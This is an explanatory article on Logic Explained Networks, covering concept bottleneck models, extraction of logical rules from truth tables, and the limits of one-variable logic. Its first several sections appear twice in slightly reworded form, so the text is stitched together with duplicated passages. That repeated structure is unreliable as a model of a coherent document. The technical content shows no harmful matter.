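# Logical rules as explanations for neural networks: Logic Explained Networks and their need for symbolic inputs

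## What does it mean to explain a neural network with logical rules?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to a bird species, or a hospital record to "survives" or "dies". The most accurate classifiers for images and text are neural networks. A neural network consists of many units, each of which multiplies every number it receives from other units by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples.

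Training a neural network produces a working classifier and a very long list of weights, but reading the weights doesn't help anyone see why a particular photograph was classified as a blackbird. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, attribute this opacity to the possibly huge number of units. Such a system is usually called a black box, a term that Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, apply to any classifier that cannot give a human-understandable explanation of its decisions. This definition depends on what counts as an explanation, and they note that researchers do not agree on what an explanation is or whether it can be formally defined.

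One proposal is to explain a neural network with logical rules. Each rule is a short formula over properties with ordinary names. Ideally, it is true whenever the network gives a certain answer and false otherwise. Rule extraction means searching a trained network for such formulas. Ciravegna and colleagues designed Logic Explained Networks (LENs), a type of neural network, to yield them.

### From pixels to predicates

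The standard test case is bird recognition, using the Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) data set of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The computer receives each photograph as a grid of pixel intensities, but a birder would explain an identification by wing colour or beak shape, not by a dark pixel. CUB includes 312 labels for such features, and Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) kept 112 of them in *Concept Bottleneck Models*.

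A concept is a property of this sort, with a readable name and a score between 0 and 1 for each input. A network might score "yellow forehead" at 0.93 for one photograph and 0.08 for the next. A predicate is the same concept read as a statement that is either true or false of the input. Usually, scores above 0.5 count as true and scores below it as false, so 0.93 becomes true and 0.08 becomes false. This conversion loses information. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two inputs with the scores (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9). Both become (false, true), so no formula over these two predicates can distinguish them.

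Koh and colleagues built the concepts into the classifier itself. Their concept bottleneck model has two parts in sequence. A concept predictor *g* turns the raw input *x* into concept scores, and a label predictor *f* turns the scores into a class, so that the prediction is

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

The label predictor receives only those 112 numbers, not the pixels. One attraction of this design is that a person can correct the numbers before the label is predicted. Koh and colleagues also graded knee x-rays for arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact, they can correct that one score and see how this affects the predicted severity.

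In 2020 tests, the bottleneck models predicted the wrong species for 20% to 24% of birds, depending on how their two parts were trained, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary one.

A bottleneck provides named concepts but no logical rule for combining them. For birds, Koh and colleagues' label predictor was a single linear layer, which computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each species. The weights show which properties count for or against an albatross, but a reader has to do arithmetic to find out which combination is enough. Replacing *f* with a LEN provides a logical formula for the step from concepts to species.

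### Reading a formula

Barbiero and colleagues trained a network of this kind on CUB and extracted formulas for the species. The one for the yellow-headed blackbird is among the shortest:

yellow-headed blackbird ↔ yellow forehead ∧ black primary colour

In words, the formula means that a bird is a yellow-headed blackbird if and only if its forehead is yellow and its main colour is black. The sign ∧ stands for AND, ∨ for OR, and ¬ for NOT. In the formula for the Laysan albatross, the crown is white, the wing pattern is solid, and the underside of the tail is *not* white. A literal is a predicate or its negation, so the albatross formula has three literals and the blackbird formula has two.

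The truth of a compound statement depends only on the truth of its parts:

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

The arrow in the last column means "if A then B" (implication). It is false only when A is true and B is false.

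In a rule about a class, the direction of the arrow matters a good deal. Ciravegna and colleagues offer "human → hands ∧ head", which makes hands and a head *necessary* for being human: nothing without them qualifies. It doesn't follow that everything with hands and a head is human, since a chimpanzee has both. An arrow from the properties to the class, as in "nose ∧ lips → human", makes the properties *sufficient*: anything that has them qualifies, though other things may qualify too. The double arrow ↔, "if and only if", asserts both directions at once, and it is the form that Ciravegna and colleagues use in their experiments. (They call the class → properties version an "IF rule", which is the reverse of what many readers would guess. The arrow is a safer guide than the label.)

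Strictly, each of these rules begins with "for all", written ∀, as in "for all birds *x*, *x* is a yellow-headed blackbird if and only if *x* has a yellow forehead and *x* is mainly black". Predicates that apply to objects, together with phrases like "for all", make up first-order logic. Papers on LENs usually drop the "for all" to save space, which makes it easy to forget that the rule covers every input, including photographs nobody has taken yet. The evidence for the rule comes from a finite collection, and Ciravegna and colleagues state that they *assume* their formulas carry over to unseen cases. The blackbird formula may separate the 200 species in CUB, but it also fits the male yellow-hooded blackbird of South America, which is not among the 200.

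One more piece of vocabulary. Any formula made of AND, OR and NOT has an equivalent in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs of literals. "Yellow forehead AND (black OR brown)" becomes "(yellow forehead AND black) OR (yellow forehead AND brown)". A formula in DNF is easy to read because each bracket describes one complete way of belonging to the class. It can also be longer than it needs to be. Ciravegna and colleagues' toy example is

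(person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose).

The formula is true exactly when "nose" is true, whatever the value of "person", so it simplifies to "nose". The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure from the 1950s, automates this kind of simplification.

### What a rule adds to a feature score

Most methods for explaining black boxes produce scores instead of formulas. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect the output. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one input and uses that model's weights to measure each feature's importance. SHAP gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. Barbiero and colleagues grant that such methods are efficient and widely used, but object that a score shows which inputs mattered, not how the network combined them.

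SHAP can give identical scores for two classifiers that follow different rules. Suppose one classifier answers "yes" (an output of 1) when a bird has a yellow forehead AND a black body, and another does so when it has a yellow forehead OR a black body. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which adds the features one at a time and averages, over every possible order, how much each addition changes the output. For a bird with both properties, we can start from a bird with neither and add them. The output changes from 0 to 1 when the second property is added in the AND classifier, and when the first is added in the OR classifier. Each property comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each scores ½ in both classifiers, even though the classifiers give different answers for every bird with exactly one of the properties.

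Scores for one of *those* birds would show the difference, but the reader would still have to collect scores from several birds and work out the rule alone, which is hard with 112 concepts.

Ciravegna and colleagues use a rule about wolves to show why the combination is worth knowing. It is an illustration, not an experimental result:

snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf

Nothing in this formula describes the animal. Presumably the wolves in the training photographs stood in snowy woods, and the network learned to recognize the scenery. A feature score might well have exposed this bias too, by showing that snow mattered, but the rule also lets us predict specific mistakes. The network will classify a husky in a snowy wood as a wolf and fail to recognize a wolf on bare rock. All of this depends on somebody having put "snow" and "tree" on the list of concepts beforehand.

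### One photograph, or the whole class

A local explanation covers a single input, while a global one covers every input, or every input in a class. LIME and SHAP produce local explanations. A decision tree, which classifies inputs by applying a series of tests, provides both kinds. In a tree that classifies birds, the path for one bird is a local rule, and the paths that end in "albatross" together form a global rule for that class.

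Logical formulas make the passage from local to global fairly simple. For a photograph of a face, a local explanation might be "nose ∧ lips → human". For a person photographed from behind, Ciravegna and colleagues suggest "feet ∧ hair ∧ ears → human". Joining the two conditions with OR gives

(nose ∧ lips) ∨ (feet ∧ hair ∧ ears) → human,

which is in DNF on the left-hand side and covers both photographs.

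Explanations can also be post hoc or inherent. A post hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that was not designed to be explained. An inherent explanation comes from a model designed to explain its own predictions. A decision tree is the clearest example of such a model, because the rules that explain its predictions are the same rules it uses to make them.

A post hoc method that looks for "hooked beak" inside an ordinary network will fail if the network never learned that concept. Koh and colleagues tested this in 2020 by using a linear model to predict bird attributes from the internal activity of a standard network. The linear model got about 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models, which were trained to predict the attributes.

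### The case for logic, as its proponents put it

Ciravegna and colleagues claim that logical explanations have several advantages over other concept-based ones. Three of these claims matter most here.

The first is clarity, because a formula is a rigorous and unambiguous statement. d'Avila Garcez and Odense similarly argue that logic is comprehensible because it is compositional, so the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts. This is right about the connectives, since AND means exactly what the table above gives for it. It is less obviously right about the predicates, whose meaning comes from whatever the concept predictor responds to. d'Avila Garcez and Odense also warn that without a principled link between the logic and the data, one could take any network to represent any body of knowledge.

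A concept score for birds may not track the feature it is named after. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy labels in the CUB bird dataset by majority vote, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow photograph is labelled "black wings", even when no wing is visible. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) trained a model on such labels that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image. They found that its scores for body, wing and tail concepts used the head as a stand-in, and they point out that a "curved beak" score could likewise track cues to the species as a whole. They audited concept bottleneck models and a close relative, not LENs, but a LEN that takes its inputs from such a concept predictor has the same problem. Its rule "curved beak ∧ black wings" would then be easy to read but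 would describe something other than beaks and wings.

Ciravegna and colleagues call the second advantage modularity, meaning that small explanations combine into larger ones, as with the face and the person seen from behind. Combining them is logically sound, because if each of two conditions is sufficient for a class, then meeting either one is sufficient. But a rule drawn from one photograph may not hold for others. For example, "nose ∧ lips → human" is false if the data include the chimpanzee. The combined formula also gets longer as local rules are added, unless many inputs share the same rule.

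Then there is measurability, which seems to me the strongest of the claims.

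## What does it mean to explain a neural network with logical rules?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might assign a photograph to a bird species, or a hospital record to "survives" or "dies". The most accurate classifiers for images and text are neural networks, which consist of many simple units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs are close to the right answers on a set of examples.

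Training a neural network produces a working classifier and a very long list of weights, but reading the weights won't help anyone see why a particular photograph was classified as a blackbird. In *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025) attribute this opacity to the possibly huge number of units. Such a system is usually called a black box, a term that Ciravegna, Barbiero and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Explained Networks*, apply to any classifier that cannot give a human-understandable explanation of its decisions. This definition depends on what counts as an explanation, and they note that researchers do not agree on that, or on whether anyone could define it formally.

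One proposal is to explain a neural network with logical rules. A rule here is a short formula over properties with ordinary names. Ideally, it is true exactly when the network gives a certain answer. Rule extraction is the search for such formulas in a trained network. Logic Explained Networks (LENs) are neural networks that Ciravegna and colleagues designed to yield these formulas.

### From pixels to predicates

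Bird recognition is the standard test case. The Caltech-UCSD Birds (CUB) data set contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. A computer receives each photograph as a grid of pixel intensities, but a birder would explain an identification by wing colour or beak shape, not by saying "this pixel is dark". CUB includes 312 labels for such features, and *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) uses 112 of them.

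A concept is a property of this sort, with a readable name and a score between 0 and 1 for each input. A network might score "yellow forehead" at 0.93 for one photograph and 0.08 for the next. A predicate is the same concept read as a statement that is either true or false of the input. The usual way to turn the score into a truth value is to apply a threshold of 0.5, so that 0.93 becomes true and 0.08 becomes false. This loses information. *Entropy-based Logic Explanations of Neural Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two inputs with the scores (0.1, 0.7) and (0.2, 0.9). Both become (false, true), so no formula over these two predicates can distinguish them.

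Koh and colleagues built the concepts into the classifier itself. Their concept bottleneck model has two parts in sequence. A concept predictor *g* turns the raw input *x* into concept scores, and a label predictor *f* turns the scores into a class, so that the prediction is

*ŷ* = *f*(*g*(*x*)).

The label predictor receives only those 112 numbers, not the pixels. One advantage of this design is that a person can correct the numbers before the model predicts a label. The same team also used it to grade knee x-rays for arthritis. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an artefact, they can correct that one score and see how the predicted severity changes.

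In their 2020 tests on birds, the bottleneck models got between 20% and 24% of species wrong, depending on how the two parts were trained, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the x-rays, the bottleneck models did at least as well as the ordinary one.

A bottleneck supplies concepts but not a rule for combining them. To classify birds, Koh and colleagues used a single linear layer as the label predictor *f*, which computes a weighted sum of the concept scores for each species. The weights show which properties count for or against an albatross, but a reader has to do arithmetic to find out which combination of properties is enough. Replacing *f* with a LEN gives a logical formula for this step.

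### Reading a formula

Barbiero and colleagues trained a network of this kind on CUB and extracted formulas for the species. The one for the yellow-headed blackbird is among the shortest:

yellow-headed blackbird ↔ yellow forehead ∧ black primary colour

In words, the formula for the yellow-headed blackbird is "A bird is a yellow-headed blackbird if and only if its forehead is yellow and its main colour is black." The sign ∧ stands for AND, ∨ for OR, and ¬ for NOT. The formula for the Laysan albatross includes a NOT: the crown is white, the wing pattern is solid, and the underside of the tail is *not* white. A literal is a predicate or its negation, so the albatross formula has three literals and the blackbird formula has two.

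The truth of a compound statement depends only on the truth of its parts:

| A | B | A AND B | A OR B | A → B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | false | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | true |

The arrow in the last column means "if A then B" (implication), which is false only when A is true and B is false.

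In a rule about a class, the direction of the arrow matters a good deal. Ciravegna and colleagues offer "human → hands ∧ head", which makes hands and a head *necessary* for being human: nothing without them qualifies. It doesn't follow that everything with hands and a head is human, since a chimpanzee has both. An arrow from the properties to the class, as in "nose ∧ lips → human", makes the properties *sufficient*: anything that has them qualifies, though other things may qualify too. The double arrow ↔, "if and only if", asserts both directions at once, and it is the form they use in their experiments. (They call the class → properties version an "IF rule", which is the reverse of what many readers would guess. The arrow is a safer guide than the label.)

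In full, each of these rules begins with "for all" (∀): for all birds *x*, *x* is a yellow-headed blackbird if and only if *x* has a yellow forehead and *x* is mainly black. Logic that combines predicates about objects with phrases like "for all" is called first-order logic. Papers on LENs often omit the "for all" to save space, but the rule still covers every input, including photographs nobody has taken yet. The evidence for it comes from a finite collection, and Ciravegna and colleagues state that they *assume* their formulas carry over to unseen cases. The blackbird formula may separate the 200 species in CUB, but the male yellow-hooded blackbird of South America, which is not among the 200, also fits the description.

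One more piece of vocabulary. Any formula made of AND, OR and NOT has an equivalent in disjunctive normal form (DNF), an OR of ANDs of literals. "Yellow forehead AND (black OR brown)" becomes "(yellow forehead AND black) OR (yellow forehead AND brown)". A formula in DNF is easy to read because each bracket describes one complete way of belonging to the class. It can also be longer than it needs to be. A toy example from Ciravegna and colleagues is

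(person ∧ nose) ∨ (¬person ∧ nose).

The formula is true exactly when "nose" is true, regardless of "person", so it simplifies to "nose". The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard procedure from the 1950s, makes such simplifications mechanically.

### What a rule adds to a feature score

Most methods for explaining black boxes produce scores instead of formulas. A saliency map marks the pixels that most affect the output. LIME fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour near one input and uses that model's weights as importance scores. SHAP gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction. Barbiero and colleagues grant that such methods are efficient and widely used, but object that a reader learns from a score which inputs mattered, not how the network combined them.

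Suppose one classifier answers "yes" when a bird has a yellow forehead AND a black body, and another answers "yes" when it has a yellow forehead OR a black body. SHAP is based on the Shapley value, which adds the features one at a time and averages, over every possible order, how much each addition changes the output. For a bird with both properties, the calculation can start from a bird with neither and add them in either order. The output changes from 0 to 1 when the second property is added in the AND classifier, and when the first is added in the OR classifier. Each property is added first in one order and second in the other, so its average is ½ in both classifiers. The scores are identical, even though the two classifiers disagree about every bird that has exactly one of the properties.

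Scores for one of *those* birds would show the difference. But the reader would then have to collect scores from several birds and work out the rule alone, which is hard with 112 concepts.

Ciravegna and colleagues use a rule about wolves to show why the combination is worth knowing. It is an illustration, not an experimental result:

snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf

Nothing in this formula concerns the animal. Presumably the wolves in the training photographs stood in snowy woods, and the network learned to recognize the scenery. A feature score might well have exposed this bias too, but the rule also lets us predict specific mistakes. The network will classify a husky in a snowy wood as a wolf and will miss a wolf on bare rock. We can get this rule only if somebody has already put "snow" and "tree" on the list of concepts.

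### One photograph, or the whole class

A local explanation covers a single input, while a global one covers every input, or every input in a class. LIME and SHAP give local explanations. A decision tree, which classifies inputs through a series of tests, gives both kinds. In a tree that classifies birds, the path for one bird is a local rule, and all the paths that end in "albatross" together form a global rule for that class.

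Logical formulas make the passage from local to global fairly simple. For a photograph of a face, a local explanation might be "nose ∧ lips → human". For a person with their back to the camera, Ciravegna and colleagues suggest "feet ∧ hair ∧ ears → human". Joining the two conditions with OR gives

(nose ∧ lips) ∨ (feet ∧ hair ∧ ears) → human,

which covers both photographs.

Explanations can also be either post hoc or inherent. A post hoc explanation is produced after training, for a model that was not designed to be explained. An inherent explanation comes from the model itself, which was designed to provide it. A decision tree is the simplest example of a model with inherent explanations, because its rules are the classifier.

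The difference matters in practice even at the level of concepts. A post hoc method that looks for "hooked beak" inside an ordinary network will fail if nothing in the network corresponds to it. Koh and colleagues tested this in 2020 by using a linear model to predict bird attributes from a standard network's internal activity. The linear model got about 9% of the attributes wrong, compared with about 3% for the bottleneck models, which were trained to predict them.

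### The case for logic, as its proponents put it

Ciravegna and colleagues claim that logical explanations have several advantages over other concept-based explanations, including clarity, modularity and measurability. Writing an explanation in logical notation doesn't guarantee any of these, so each needs testing.

They call a formula clear because it is a rigorous and unambiguous statement. d'Avila Garcez and Odense similarly argue that logic is comprehensible because it is compositional, so the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of the parts. This is true of the connectives, since AND means exactly what the table above gives for it. It is less obviously true of the predicates, whose meaning comes from whatever the concept predictor actually responds to. d'Avila Garcez and Odense also warn that without a principled link between the logic and the data, one could take any network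 to represent any body of knowledge.

Koh and colleagues cleaned up the noisy labels in the bird dataset CUB by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow photograph is labelled "black wings", even when no wing is visible. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) examined what models trained on such labels respond to. They built a model that computes each concept score from a small patch of the image, and found that it computed its scores for body, wing and tail concepts from the head instead. They point out that a score named "curved beak" could likewise track cues to the species as a whole. They audited concept bottleneck models and a close relative, not LENs, but Barbiero and colleagues also trained their concept predictor on majority-vote labels, so their formulas may have the same problem. The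 formula "curved beak ∧ black wings" could be easy to read and still describe something other than beaks and wings.

Modularity means that small explanations combine into larger ones, as with the face and the person seen from behind. Combining them is logically sound, because if each of two conditions is sufficient for a class, then having either one is sufficient. But the rules being combined may be false. A rule drawn from one photograph describes that photograph and may not hold for others. For example, "nose ∧ lips → human" is false once the data include the chimpanzee. The combined formula also grows as local rules are added, unless many inputs share the same rule.

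The claim that formulas are measurable is better supported, because a formula returns true or false for any input. Anyone can run it on photographs held back from training and count how often it matches the true class or the network's own answer. These two counts can differ. The wolf formula could match the network on every test photograph and still be wrong about every wolf on grass. Neither count measures whether reading the formula helps someone understand the network. Ciravegna and colleagues use the number of terms in the formula as a rough proxy for that.

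## How does a Logic Explained Network turn its predictions into a formula?

A Logic Explained Network is a function from concept scores to class scores. With *k* concepts and *r* classes, it has the form

*f* : [0,1]ᵏ → [0,1]ʳ,

so every number going in or coming out lies between 0 and 1. Ciravegna and colleagues proposed this definition in 2021, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published their paper in 2023. They set one strict condition: each of the *k* inputs must have a description that people understand. In their bird experiment, a concept predictor turns each CUB photograph into 108 concept scores, and the LEN turns those into 200 species scores. That makes 200 formulas to extract, one per output.

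The network's inputs and outputs are restricted to [0,1] so that rounding them gives truth values. A truth table can then describe the function from the rounded inputs to the rounded output.

### Building the truth table

Extraction starts once training has finished. For a single class, it goes as follows.

1. Run the available inputs through the network and record the score for the class.
2. Cut the concept scores and the class score at 0.5, so that each becomes true or false.
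3. Write one row per input, with the concepts in the first columns and the network's answer in the last. This is the empirical truth table.
4. For every row that ends in "true", write an AND-clause. It contains each concept that is true in the row and the negation of each concept that is false.
5. Join the clauses with OR and delete duplicates.
6. If the result is too long, drop the clauses that cover very few inputs, and simplify the rest with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm.

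Let *O* be the set of inputs for which the network outputs "true", and let φ*₍c₎* be the AND-clause for an input *c*. The formula for the class is the OR of φ*₍c₎* over all *c* in *O*. The clause for one input is a local explanation, and the whole formula is the global explanation for the class.

Ciravegna and colleagues illustrate this with "exclusive or" (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Suppose a LEN has learned XOR for two concepts, *c*₁ and *c*₂. They take two inputs, (0.2, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.3). Adding, say, (0.1, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.8) completes the table:

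| Scores | *c*₁ | *c*₂ | Network's answer | AND-clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.7) | false | true | true | ¬*c*₁ ∧ *c*₂ |
| (0.6, 0.3) | true | false | true | *c*₁ ∧ ¬*c*₂ |
| (0.1, 0.4) | false | false | false | none |
| (0.9, 0.8) | true | true | false | none |

Joining the two clauses gives

(¬*c*₁ ∧ *c*₂) ∨ (*c*₁ ∧ ¬*c*₂),

which is the definition of XOR. Quine–McCluskey can't shorten it. The algorithm works by merging clauses that differ in a single literal, as "person ∧ nose" and "¬person ∧ nose" do, and these two clauses differ in both.

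XOR is a small but well-chosen example because no weighted sum with a cut-off can compute it. Each concept alone would have to push the sum over the cut-off, and both together would have to leave it under. A linear label predictor like the one Koh and colleagues used for birds therefore can't learn XOR, but a network with a hidden layer can. *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021), a software paper from the same research group, demonstrates the library on XOR. Its network has hidden layers of ten and four units and trains on the four possible rows, and the library returns the formula above.

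### What the table leaves out

A table for two concepts needs only four rows, but one for 108 concepts would need 2¹⁰⁸, or about 3 × 10³², far more than CUB's 11,788 photographs could fill. The formula from step 5 is false for every combination of concepts missing from the table, whatever the network would predict for it. If each clause mentioned all 108 concepts, a new photograph would satisfy the formula only by matching an earlier one on all of them. Ciravegna and colleagues avoid this by first pruning the network until each class depends on only a few concepts. They then build the table from those concepts alone, so a class that depends on four concepts needs at most 16 rows.

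They also report that many inputs share the same clause, so the formula for a class often stays short even when it covers many examples. For the birds, this is partly because of the majority-vote labels. With a perfect concept predictor, all photographs of a species would have the same row, and the formula would be a single AND-clause even before simplification. This probably helps explain why the blackbird and albatross formulas are so simple. Their hospital data, from the intensive-care database MIMIC-II, have 90 features per patient and no such averaging, so the table has to include real differences between patients in the same class.

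Step 6 drops rare clauses because they may reflect noise. A clause that covers one photograph in a thousand may come from a mislabelled picture, and Ciravegna and colleagues call including such clauses a sort of "explanation overfitting". However, the clause may also describe an unusual but genuine member of the class, which the shortened formula will not cover.

The information lost in rounding causes a different problem. The network may accept one input and reject another that rounds to the same row. Step 4 still adds a clause for that row, so the formula accepts both inputs, including the one the network rejects.

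The six steps use only the network's inputs and predictions, except that pruning has already determined which columns to keep. *LogicCBMs* (2025) describes the LEN method similarly, as a truth table of rounded concepts taken from a fully trained model. It proposes instead a concept-based model with built-in learnable logic operations, so that the logic is part of how the model classifies. A formula read from a truth table only summarizes which inputs the network accepted, and the network may have computed its answers quite differently.

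In one type of LEN, the ψ network, the formula follows the network's computation more closely. Its hidden units also produce scores between 0 and 1, so each unit can have its own truth table. For XOR, one hidden unit might learn *h*₁ = ¬*c*₁ ∧ *c*₂, another *h*₂ = *c*₁ ∧ ¬*c*₂, and the output unit *h*₁ ∨ *h*₂. Substituting the hidden units' formulas into the output unit's formula gives the XOR formula again.

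The same substitution works for a chain of LENs. Ciravegna and colleagues built one for Varieties of Democracy, a data set on the political systems of 202 countries since 1789. The first LEN uses 483 low-level indicators, such as media bias or a ban on parties, to predict 82 broader indices, such as freedom of expression. The second uses those indices to predict whether the country is an electoral democracy. A reader can keep the formula over the 82 indices or replace each index with its own formula over the indicators.

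Combining the formulas for several classes can also show what holds for the whole data set. If every input belongs to some class, the OR of all the class formulas is true of every input. Suppose the formula for "wolf" is "snow" and the formula for "husky" is "¬snow ∧ collar". Their OR simplifies to "snow ∨ collar", so every photograph in the collection shows snow or a collar. In general, this step requires rewriting an OR of ANDs as an AND of ORs, and Ciravegna and colleagues warn that the rewritten formula can be exponentially longer.

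### Which arrow the training supports

The steps above produce the right-hand side of a rule, the φ in "class ↔ φ". Which way the arrow points depends on the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

Let *y* be 1 for an input that belongs to the class and 0 for one that doesn't, and let *f* be the network's score for the class. Ciravegna and colleagues give a loss for each kind of rule, in each case a sum over the training inputs:

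class → φ: Σ max(0, *y* − *f*)

φ → class: Σ max(0, *f* − *y*)

class ↔ φ: −Σ [*y* log *f* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *f*)]

The two-way loss is cross-entropy, the usual choice for training classifiers. (The 2021 preprint prints it without the minus sign. Minimizing that version would reward wrong answers.) Two mistakes show how the losses differ:

| Mistake | *y* | *f* | Loss for class → φ | Loss for φ → class | Loss for class ↔ φ |
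|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A member gets a low score | 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 1.20 |
| A non-member gets a high score | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.61 |

The class → φ loss penalizes a network for excluding members of the class but not for including non-members. If training succeeds, φ is true of every member, so it gives necessary conditions for membership. The φ → class loss penalizes only the inclusion of non-members, so φ gives sufficient conditions. Cross-entropy penalizes both mistakes, so it supports class ↔ φ.

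A useless network can satisfy either one-way loss perfectly, by accepting every input if the loss penalizes only missed members, or by rejecting every input if it penalizes only admitted outsiders. Ciravegna and colleagues therefore require some further condition on how the network behaves away from the training data, such as a restriction on its biases (the constants that units add to their weighted sums). They trained all their supervised models with cross-entropy, so their experiments don't show how well either one-way loss works.

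The arrow also determines which ways of shortening the formula are safe. Deleting a clause from an OR makes φ true of fewer inputs. If φ was sufficient for the class, it still is, but if it was necessary, some members of the class may no longer satisfy it. Deleting a literal from an AND-clause makes φ true of more inputs, so a necessary condition stays necessary, but a sufficient one may now be true of inputs outside the class. Either deletion can make a double-arrow rule false, so a user who drops rare clauses from the OR in step 6 runs this risk.

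To explain another classifier, Ciravegna and colleagues replace *y* with that classifier's output. They also describe a version without labels, in which training maximizes the mutual information between the concepts and the outputs. This pushes each input towards a single output while keeping several outputs in use. Each output then defines a cluster, and the extracted formula holds for every input in that cluster but does not link the concepts to a class. In their example, "soccer ball ∨ foot" is true for a cluster of images. Someone still has to decide what the cluster represents, if anything.

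### How much first-order logic is this?

Ciravegna and colleagues present their formulas as first-order logic, and with the quantifier written out, they are. A typical one has the form

∀*c*: class(*c*) ↔ *c*₂(*c*) ∧ ¬*c*₅(*c*).

The formula uses very little of first-order logic. It has one variable, with a single "for all" in front, and every predicate takes one argument, so all the predicates concern the same input.

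Rules of this kind amount to propositional logic, which deals only with whole statements that are true or false and the connectives between them. A reader can check the rule for a particular bird by filling in that bird's truth values and looking up the answer in a truth table. To find out whether one such rule follows from others, the reader can erase every "for all" and "(*c*)" and compare truth tables. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) explicitly uses the same restricted language, with only universally quantified statements and one-place predicates and functions, because it considers single inputs.

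The restriction begins to matter when a class depends on how several objects are related. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2023), in *Relational Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the example of a grandparent:

(∃*u*: parent(*x*, *u*) ∧ parent(*u*, *y*)) → grandparent(*x*, *y*)

In words, if there is someone, *u*, whose parent is *x* and who is a parent of *y*, then *x* is a grandparent of *y*. The sign ∃ stands for "there is". The rule needs a two-place predicate, "parent", and three variables, one of which refers to a person who doesn't appear in the conclusion. (The outer brackets matter. If "there is a *u*" covered the arrow too, anybody who isn't a child of *x* would make the sentence true.)

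No combination of one-place predicates about a single person can replace this rule. A LEN could learn that grandparents tend to be old and grey-haired, but these traits don't define a grandparent. If somebody added the concept "has a child who is a parent" to the inputs, the LEN would find a perfect one-literal formula, but whoever labelled the concept would already have done the relational reasoning.

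Another option is to treat each complete fact, such as "Abe is a parent of Homer", as a separate input. Logicians call a predicate with names in all its places a ground atom. *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains* (2026) defines the Herbrand base as the set of all ground atoms that the predicates and names allow. This set grows quickly. For 100 people, a one-place predicate such as "old" gives 100 ground atoms, a two-place predicate such as "parent" gives 100 × 100 = 10,000, and a three-place predicate gives a million.

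The formulas also get longer. Written in ground atoms, the condition for "Abe is a grandparent of Bart" is an OR of 100 AND-clauses, one for each person who could be Abe's child and Bart's parent. Covering all 10,000 pairs of people turns the single line above into a million clauses, none of which apply to a 101st person.

d'Avila Garcez and Odense describe this as a limit on any network that has one neuron per atom, which is how the inputs of a LEN work. If the domain is infinite, such a network would need infinitely many neurons. Most modern systems that combine networks with first-order logic avoid the problem by giving the *objects* to the network as inputs. For example, a network could take the pixels of two handwritten digits, *x* and *y*, and have one output neuron for "*x* is smaller than *y*". The same neuron then serves for every pair of images. Each run gives the truth value for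 one pair only, however, so a rule containing "there is a *u*" still requires a search through the candidates for *u*.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives another reason why relational rules are harder to learn. First-order logic allows general statements that nobody could naturally write as a fixed list of attributes, but it also vastly increases the number of possible rules. Programs that search for such rules need help, such as background knowledge or limits on a rule's form. The one-variable language of LENs is a restriction, but it is also part of why extraction is so simple, because a table with a fixed set of columns is enough.

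### Networks that can handle relations

Despite the similar name, Logical Neural Networks work almost the other way round from Logic Explained Networks (LENs). With a LEN, people train a network and then extract a formula. Riegel, Gray and colleagues (2020), in *Logical Neural Networks*, start from the formulas and build a network in the same shape, with a neuron for every proposition and every AND, OR, NOT or implication. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) separates networks whose neurons are logical operators from networks that training pushes towards true-or-false behaviour so that logic can be extracted from them. Logical Neural Networks fit the first category and LENs the second.

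The neurons compute with degrees of truth. In the simplest version, AND is max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), so inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7, while two inputs of 1 give 1, as in ordinary logic. Training can change how much each input counts. The general form for AND is

*g*(β − Σ *w*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ)),

where *g* keeps the result between 0 and 1. An input that falls short of full truth lowers the result in proportion to its weight *w*ᵢ. With β and all the weights equal to 1, the simple version returns.

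Each neuron holds a lower and an upper bound on the truth of its statement. If the bounds are 0 and 1, the truth value is unknown. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, the network's information is contradictory, and training is meant to reduce such contradictions. Inference runs in both directions. If "*x* → *y*" is fully true and *x* is at least 0.9 true, the simple version of inference gives *y* a lower bound of 0.9.

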